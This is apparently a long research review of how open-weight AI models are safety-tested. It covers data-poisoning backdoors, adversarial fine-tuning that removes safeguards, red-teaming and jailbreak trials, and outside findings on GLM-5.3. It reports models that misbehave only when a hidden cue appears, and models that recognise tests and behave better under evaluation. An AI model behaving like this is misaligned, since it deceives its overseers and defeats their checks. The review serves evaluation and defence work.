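One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

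The same happened with code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers like code. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained a code-related cue.

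Testers can look for this by putting a feature of the training data, such as its format or subject, into questions about something else. That works only if they know what the training data was, and people who download a variant often don't.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found an even less intuitive problem. They told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* had already shown that misalignment can pass from one model to another through number lists, even after numbers with sinister associations were filtered out.

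Clarke and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. A hidden response to a cue like this is called a backdoor. Training on 100,000 of the original lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

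The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name always appeared together in the first copy's training, so it was unclear which of them German went with. Training tended to link German to the task, so the habit didn't show up in normal conversation. The clean lists showed the same task without any German, which left the name as the more likely cause.

The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, about the same as before training. When 80% of the examples were clean instead, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction didn't change.

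For a trusted tester, this means a dataset can seem harmless when used alone but cause harm once someone combines it with their own clean data. Clarke and colleagues used small models and deliberately constructed data, so the experiment doesn't show that this happens often. It does give testers a reason to try realistic mixtures and to include the cues found in each part.

Developers could also be clearer about what their own results cover. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a notice saying that safety results apply only to the release tested, and that anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version must evaluate it again. The notice would also state that such a document can't ensure that later versions stay safe.

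### OpenAI's adversarial test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. This does not measure what a determined attacker could do by training the model further.

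The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own advanced training methods to gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models the company planned to release. They first removed the model's safeguards, producing a copy that almost never refused harmful requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

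OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, also covers AI self-improvement. The researchers left self-improvement out because the model was far from the danger level and they did not expect fine-tuning to change this. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

To judge the marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High.

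On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The version fine-tuned to remove refusals scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testers who could only chat with the released model might have seen only refusals. The fine-tuned version still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but at least one other open model came close on three of the four tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found the fine-tuned model about as capable as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

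Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish. They had not fine-tuned the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

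They also recommend considering absolute risk, because a series of small steps, like those between GPT-2's versions, could eventually make open models dangerous. OpenAI considered absolute risk by using the High threshold.

OpenAI measured hate and harassment only in the model's default version, and the study did not test for toxicity. In a deliberately difficult set of conversations, about 17% of gpt-oss-120b's replies in the harassment and threats category broke OpenAI's policy, compared with about 30% for its closed model o4-mini. We can't tell from those figures how often a customer-service variant would insult people.

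### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, METR (which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities), and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini after similar adversarial training. They also questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

This allowed them to criticise the design, but it was not an independent attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous. SecureBio's separate tests of the fine-tuned model gave some outside evidence about the result. METR did not assess all the model's abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

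The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and created a test that used unpublished procedures, so that the model could not have seen the answers online. It also replaced an outdated virology test and reported more clearly which failures were refusals.

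OpenAI declined to apply stronger supporting software to all its tests because it had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting published laboratory procedures, despite a recommendation to remove it because it was an imperfect match to real-world risk.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight. Of the six it considered most urgent, METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. Such criteria mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, so the verdict could depend on how much weight OpenAI gave the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did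 not reveal them.

Readers therefore have a detailed account of the scores but can't check how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, and it says its conclusions didn't change.

### How to read a failed attack

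Let $s$ be the highest score that testers reach by fine-tuning a model, and $S$ the highest that anyone could reach with the same weights. Then

$$S \ge s$$

The testers' best result is a lower bound on what others could achieve. A result above the danger level therefore gives the developer good reason to withhold the weights, but others could still exceed that level even if the testers don't. OpenAI's model card, for example, notes that better methods could substantially increase the model's cybersecurity scores.

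Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their cybersecurity training data included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools. They also did not try restoring the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can keep working on published weights for years and can use methods invented after the developer's test.

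A failed fine-tuning attempt is informative when the testers had better resources than most of the likely attackers. OpenAI had its own training methods, expert data and far more computing power than a typical criminal. If an attack by such a team barely improves a model, a less skilled group using similar methods probably won't do much better. A failed attempt by two volunteers over a weekend would be much weaker evidence.

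It also helps to know whether more effort was still improving the results. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried several additional methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. Having the biology model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help either. Letting the model retry hacking puzzles did help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

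The conclusion depends on which attackers the developer considered. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider groups with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. A criminal could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the retraining.

### Do adversarial tests exaggerate the risk?

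Most people who download a model won't spend a million dollars making it dangerous. OpenAI's near-zero refusal rate after adversarial training therefore doesn't show how often the average fine-tuned assistant would refuse, and multiplying the worst result by the number of downloads would overstate the risk. To estimate ordinary risk, a developer needs to test variants fine-tuned on the kinds of data that ordinary users have.

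An adversarial test shows what becomes possible once a model's weights are public. For severe harms such as a biological attack, this matters even if very few people would try, because one success could be catastrophic. People who couldn't do the training themselves can also use a dangerous variant if one skilled person publishes it for download.

Knowing the worst case is much less useful for toxicity. Anyone can train a capable text model to write abuse. Researchers showed this in 2019 by fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist positions. A developer that repeats the exercise will learn little that helps it choose between two models. It will learn more by measuring how often variants trained for tutoring, translation or customer support become abusive by accident.

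Adversarial testing may also miss some of the harm that ordinary fine-tuning causes. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment as models trained on insecure code. A developer that tested only a variant with its safeguards removed could therefore miss the risk that a customer's coding assistant will still refuse to help with a crime but give violent advice to someone who says they are bored.

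## How structured red-teaming compares

Testers who chat with a model or fine-tune it often decide for themselves what to try. In structured red-teaming, the developer makes many of those choices beforehand. It recruits experts and assigns them harms to look for. The experts follow a protocol, which may involve chatting with the model, fine-tuning it, or both, and someone scores what they find.

Much of what developers call red-teaming has less structure than this. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words of rules and strategies, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Someone who reads only that a developer "red-teamed" its model therefore knows very little about what the testers did.

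### The steps of an exercise

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights and worries that people will use the model to harass others. The developer first has to turn that worry into goals that testers can pursue, such as getting the model to write a message that would frighten a named colleague into resigning.

A developer planning a red-teaming exercise has to decide which attackers it is worried about, since a teenager with a free evening will try less than an organised group with months to spare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify six characteristics of the attacker before testing starts, including technical skill, money and time. A developer that has done this can't easily dismiss a bad result by saying that only an unusually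 determined attacker would have got it.

The developer then recruits people who know the harm being tested. Someone who has moderated an online forum may recognise a veiled threat that an engineer would miss. For technical harms, testers without the right knowledge can't tell whether an attack has worked. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers attack Anthropic's models. Some attacks, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, needed expert knowledge to evaluate, and the researchers did not know whether the workers had that knowledge.

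With 12 testers and ten goals, the developer might ask each tester to attempt every goal once in English and once in another language, for a total of 240 attempts. A grid of these attempts makes gaps easy to see. If no tester speaks Polish, for example, the developer knows it has learned nothing about threats in Polish.

The testers record every attempt, including failures, and the exact version of the model. Six frightening messages in ten attempts are much more worrying than six in 240.

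People who did not make the attempts should then score them against written criteria, because judgements of success vary widely. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" for their testers. They later asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attempts for how well the tester had got the model to say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester, where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

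Finally, the developer fixes what it can and tests again. The retest should include some attacks that the developer did not use while making the fix, because a model can learn to refuse particular prompts while still complying when someone rewords them. In our example, the developer could set aside three of the ten goals for the retest.

Fixing a weakness before release can be valuable. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before deployment. OpenAI could rely on its fix because it hosts GPT-5, whereas users can remove a fix from an open-weight model by training it further.

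### Structured and informal testing side by side

The table compares a typical structured exercise with a typical period of informal early access, in which testers use the model as they like and report what they notice.

| | Informal early access | Structured red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever testers happen to try, so gaps are hard to see | The harms and languages on the list, so gaps are visible, but nobody looks for unlisted harms |
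| Depth | Usually shallow, because few testers pursue one failure for long | Greater for the assigned harms, if the experts have enough time and access |
| Realism | Close to everyday use, if the testers resemble future users | Close to deliberate misuse, if the testers resemble likely attackers |
| Cost | Low, often just hosting and someone to read reports | Higher, because of experts' fees, scoring and retests |
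| Surprise findings | More likely, especially with varied testers | Less likely outside the assigned harms, unless testers have free time |
| Repeatability | Low, because testers seldom keep full records | Higher, because new testers can attempt the same tasks |
| What a clean result means | Frequent failures are unlikely in similar use, if testers report what they see | These testers did not reach these goals in the time they had |

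A developer can combine the two approaches, for instance by assigning harms for most of a session and leaving the last half-hour free. Ganguli and colleagues think combining them may be worthwhile because testers can discover kinds of attack that aren't on any existing list. When their reviewers sorted attempts into 20 categories, "other" was among the common choices.

Repeating an exercise also requires access to the same model. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need stable access to a version even after the developer has updated it. Once weights are published, anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the tests on the same model, but the developer can no longer use the results to decide whether to publish.

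### Comparing open-ended and assigned testing

A researcher could test which approach reveals more by assigning one group of people harms to look for, letting another group explore the same model freely, and comparing what they find. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Feffer and colleagues came close, but their attackers were AI systems.

The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite them to name a harm at three levels of detail. The vaguest version might ask for physical harm, the next for loss of life, and the most specific for instructions for making a particular poison. Five sets of instructions, three types of harm and three levels of detail made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version, refined them automatically, and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts,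 20,812 were usable, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

Attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time with the vaguest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most specific. The pattern varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the vaguest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

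The results for GLM-5.2, one of the target models, show how much a narrow assignment can miss. The vaguest requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific 5.3%, because naming a severe harm tended to trigger a refusal. A developer that assigned only the poison might have concluded that the model was well protected against physical harm in general. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge counted mild successes as well as severe ones, and a vague instruction leaves more room for mild ones.

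Attackers whose instructions included worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Attackers given a definition of the harm succeeded less often, 15.1% of the time compared with 18.7% for those without one. The researchers did not vary the examples and definitions independently, so other differences between the five sets of instructions may explain part of these gaps.

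The study doesn't settle whether free exploration beats assigned testing, because even the vaguest instructions named a type of harm. Its main measure was also how often attacks succeeded, while a developer looking for unexpected failures would want to know how many different kinds each approach found. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not a replacement for them.

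In their results, changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did (1.31). If testers report few failures, that may therefore be partly because of what the developer asked them to do.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. It had first run its own tests and a fine-tuning study, and given four outside organisations early access to Inkling. According to the company, each organisation had a different assignment. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological,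 radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for sabotage, for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), and for whether the model could recognise a test.

These assignments cover harms that a few casual testers would probably never encounter. Handshake AI's work on users in distress is especially useful because ordinary chat tests can't easily cover them. None of the four organisations focused mainly on hateful or abusive replies, though Scale AI may have found some while looking for rule violations. The company's own tests included harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and audio.

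Thinking Machines also fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models on its weapons and hacking tests. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had gone further by training its variants to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Testing a variant that merely stops refusing only shows what the model can already do, and a determined attacker might also train it to do more.

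Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. This is a claim about marginal risk, so it can be true of a dangerous model if equally dangerous ones are already available. The company accepts that matching existing models isn't enough, and says it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation, accessibility, or ability to handle images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use.

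The published numbers come from standard tests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of the FORTRESS safety benchmark, while five other open-weight models scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. Inkling scored 95.9% on the benchmark's harmless prompts. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model scored 71.6% on the adversarial part and 96.9% on the harmless prompts.

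Neither card gives the number of red-teamers, the hours they worked, the attempts they made or the failures they found. The evaluations found some failures, because both cards report that the models occasionally comply with harmful requests phrased indirectly. A reader can't tell whether this happened in one attempt in five or one in 500. Thinking Machines considers such compliance typical of open-weight models and recommends adding separate filters.

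Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found Inkling's card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. He also noted that the company was holding back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing, which is the right order. The outside testers' own accounts would help, but they are hard to find. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists findings on models from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but none on Inkling.

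### Apertus 1.5

The developers of Apertus 1.5 published much more about what their testers found. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, led the project with the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) explains that every candidate for release had to go through a manual evaluation that could block it. The head of safety and security then made a recommendation to the people deciding whether to release it.

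The team tested each harm in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, because the language is spoken in Switzerland but has relatively little training data. The harms included weapons, military knowledge, propaganda, sexual abuse, hacking, false health advice and defamation. For several harms that assume a malicious user, the team also tested variants with safeguards removed.

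Three outside organisations had early access to the candidates and these variants. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, evaluated the models' hacking abilities. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, evaluated their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus evaluated their overall risk.

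In its weapons tests, the team assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. The tests did not cover making biological or nuclear weapons, because such an attacker would lack the equipment or materials. The variants with safeguards removed wrote realistic-looking recipes for other weapons, but none that the team examined was complete enough to follow at home or added to what is on the web. Neither these variants nor the ordinary candidates gave useful military information.

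Apertus 1.5 refused harmful requests about sexual abuse, including child sexual abuse, much more reliably than Apertus 1.0 and about as reliably as similar open models. Variants with its safeguards removed complied no more readily than variants of other models that people could already download. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use to hackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models.

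The clearest weakness was in Serbian. The models refused weapons requests less often in Serbian than in the other languages. In every language except Serbian, they consistently warned users about harmful health advice and almost always rejected lawsuits that had never happened when testers asked about them. Testers who spoke only the four western European languages would have missed all three problems.

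Apertus 1.0 was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, so Serbian is unlikely to be the only one with such gaps. Testing one language can't show how common they are, but finding problems with three different harms in the only low-resource language tested is a good reason to test several more before the next release. Like Thinking Machines, the team judged marginal risk, and it decided not to block the release over the health advice or the lawsuits because Apertus did better than other commonly used open-weight models.

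For hateful content, the team lists benchmarks but no manual tests. On a multilingual set of prompts, the smaller model's toxicity score was 7.9%, up from 4.7% for its Apertus 1.0 predecessor, and the larger model's was 7.0%, up from 3.7%. On a sample of English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, both sizes scored 0.5%, up from 0.2%. Xu and colleagues describe the models' toxicity as low throughout, which is fair for the English prompts. Experts assigned to look for abusive replies in several languages might have found the reason for the increases.

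The team also says it doesn't report its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it couldn't be sure they measured what they were supposed to. It withholds its detailed criteria because they could help malicious users, but offers the full manual review on request. The published appendix doesn't give the number of attempts behind each finding, so readers can't calculate failure rates. They can still see which harms the team tested, in which languages, and where the models did badly, none of which is included in Thinking Machines' verdict on Inkling.

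### Evidence from larger exercises

Some red-teaming exercises have involved hundreds of testers. In a 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from a chat assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of several models, which differed in size and safety measures, without telling them which one. The workers judged about 35% of their attempts successful.

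This design allowed a comparison that scattered chats could not. On an automated harm score, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

The nearly 39,000 attempts covered a limited range of people and attacks. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers reused templates to complete paid tasks faster. None of the 115 workers who answered a survey was under 25. Nobody tried to get harmful code from the models, although these had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the dataset. They knew the models better than the crowdworkers did, but their findings still show that a large structured exercise can benefit from some free exploration.

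Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At those rates, total pay for all the workers would have been about $58,000 to $74,000. Specialists in weapons or mental health would have charged far more per attempt.

Anthropic later ran two tests of the safeguard described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a set of classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model replies. Participants looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic first invited people to a private trial, then opened a public demonstration in February 2025.

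| | Invited trial | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run | A revised version with far fewer needless refusals and lower costs |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Effort | More than 3,000 hours over two months (estimated) | About 3,700 hours over seven days |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight, about chemical weapons |
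| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Outcome | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

We can't tell from these trials how much the extra participants mattered, because the two systems were different and the revised version may have been easier to defeat. Participants in the public demonstration also had an automated grader that quickly showed whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

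The outcomes could have differed by chance even if everything else had been the same. One in 339 participants found a universal jailbreak in the public demonstration. If each person in the invited trial had had the same chance, all 183 would have failed with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{339}\right)^{183} \approx 0.58$$

None of the 183 people in the invited trial succeeded. If they were a random sample of attackers, the 95% upper bound on the share of attackers who could defeat the system would be about 1.6%, or roughly one in 60.

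The defenses in Anthropic's public demonstration held for the first five of its seven days. If the demonstration had ended on the Friday instead of the following Monday, Anthropic would have had a clean result from a few hundred participants. A developer that schedules a week of testing before publishing weights could easily stop a day too early.

Hours of work aren't a reliable measure of effort. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI says it has addressed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack of this kind. A retest is most convincing when the people who found the flaw run it and publish the result.

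These trials tell us about testing in general more than about open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out its classifiers.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of red-teaming object that its scope is often vague. If a developer doesn't say which harms and attackers it had in mind, readers can't tell which risks a clean result covers. But specific instructions can make testers less creative. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open for this reason, though they thought that mentioning computer code might have prompted attacks that nobody tried. A developer can give open instructions and still make the scope clear afterwards by publishing what testers received and what they attempted. Apertus's developers partly clarified their scope by describing the attacker they had in mind for most harms.

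Another criticism is that developers keep the results private. This is partly justified, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers, particularly when the weights are public and the developer can't repair existing copies. But Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that most organisations also have strong incentives not to share findings that might embarrass them. Anthropic did publish its dataset, after removing possible personal information and weighing the risk that someone would use it to train a more harmful model.

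A developer that can't publish its prompts can still report, for each harm and language, how many people tried, for how long, and how often they succeeded. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions they identified, such as length, how the instructions define harm, and whether they include examples. This information would give attackers little help.

Even complete counts would not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The crowdworkers were trying to cause failures, so their 35% success rate doesn't mean that a third of normal conversations with those models were harmful. Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its purpose is to find failures and repair them. Counts can also show whether one model is easier to attack than another, if similar testers attempt the same tasks.

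Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this rose from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. A model may therefore behave better for red-teamers than for the public. Muse Spark, a Meta model that Apollo Research assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of test recognition Apollo had seen.

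Evaluators can make their tests look more like real use. Charnock and colleagues add that access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing or deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can also decline to give a verdict, which should not count as a pass. Apollo, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

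A model's recognition that it is being tested probably matters most in elaborate scenarios, such as those that give it an opportunity for sabotage. A request for cooking advice from someone who really wants to cook gives the model few clues that it is being tested, so the problem may be smaller there. This is one reason to keep some informal users even when a developer can afford experts.

Zhang quotes a more basic objection from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning. Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Informal testing has the same limitation.

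Zhang notes that even after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer planning an open release would need to decide before testing whether a similarly uncertain result should stop the release.

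## What was found after weights became public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model for as long as they like and publish the results. These results are a check on the earlier testing. If outsiders soon find a serious danger that the developer never mentioned, the early testers may have missed it.

### The limits of evidence gathered after release

Developers can't see most of what people do with published weights. The hosting site Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in a month for the open-weight model described in *GLM-5.3*, a model card from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but these are only the versions people chose to share there. The download count doesn't show whether people used the model to write spam, to fix bugs or not at all.

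This makes an absence of reported attacks weak evidence of safety. Suppose investigators trace one serious attack in 20 to the model that helped with it, and say so publicly. If attacks happen independently and we expect $\lambda$ of them, the chance that the public hears of none is $e^{-\lambda/20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda = -20 \ln 0.05 \approx 60$$

If one in 20 attacks became public, a record showing none would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 60 attacks. The one in 20 rate is assumed for illustration, and nobody knows the real rate.

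Later findings can also make early testers look worse than they were. The developer may have published the weights despite a problem that testers had reported privately. Later researchers also have more time, newer tools and each other's results to build on. The public doesn't see the faults that early testers helped to remove, so if testers found ten faults and the developer fixed nine, outsiders would see only the tenth and might conclude that the testing had failed. We can't measure exactly what early testing achieved, because that would require publishing the same model's weights for the first time both with and without it.

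### GLM-5.3 before its weights came out

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company made it by further training the base model of GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that this training included deliberate practice at finding software flaws. Z.ai writes in its model card that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

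The largest gains were in exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking a browser component through known bugs, Z.ai reports that scores rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Scores on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known bug, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%.

Because of these abilities, Z.ai held back the weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the company's plan. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai would then widen access and open an API, and would publish the weights once it had completed the necessary safety evaluations and preparations. But Z.ai also promised in the announcement to publish the weights two weeks after launch, as the Italian technology firm noze points out in its own *GLM-5.3*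 (2026). If the evaluations had gone badly, Z.ai would have had to break one of these promises. It published the weights on 28 August, on schedule.

The stages overlapped from the start. Lambert notes that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At first, though, Z.ai limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reports.

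The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of GLM-5.3 were still to come. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. It had previously appeared as Ox Alpha on sites such as OpenRouter, where people tried it without knowing who had made it.

As far as is known, Z.ai's partners mostly tested other people's software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article calls their work "intensive red-teaming", but the results it gives are 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These results suggest that the model can help defenders, but don't show whether anyone tried to make it help a criminal.

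It is also unclear what the two-week evaluation added. Z.ai's public register of vulnerabilities already had more than 2,400 entries on the day of the announcement, so the partners must have found nearly all of them beforehand. Axios attributes them to Z.ai's GLM models in general, not to GLM-5.3 alone. When noze examined the register on 18 August, one firm, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of the findings, a Tsinghua laboratory 325 and a Nankai laboratory 212. In noze's view, the figures reflect a disclosure programme with many participants, not a model's ability.

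Z.ai said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Lambert describes two of them, a classifier that screens users' requests and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Both run on Z.ai's own platform, so people who download the weights don't get them. The company also said it had trained the model to behave safely. The published weights do include the effects of that training. But the model card contains only benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, with no account of what the partners found or what Z.ai changed in response, so a reader can't tell whether the evaluation altered the weights.

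### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

In an analysis published for Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious users, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

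Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict its own model with similar abilities, so it had an interest in this result. The comparison also favours Claude, because Anthropic can put filters around a model it hosts. But anyone who doubts the finding can test the same weights, which is much harder with a closed model.

Better refusal training would not have stopped a skilled attacker, who could remove it by fine-tuning. It might have stopped people who can run a 753-billion-parameter model but can't retrain it. Running one is easier than its size suggests. Companies such as Fireworks and Baseten host open-weight models for customers, and noze describes a program that slowly runs GLM-5.2, a model of the same size, with about 25 gigabytes of memory.

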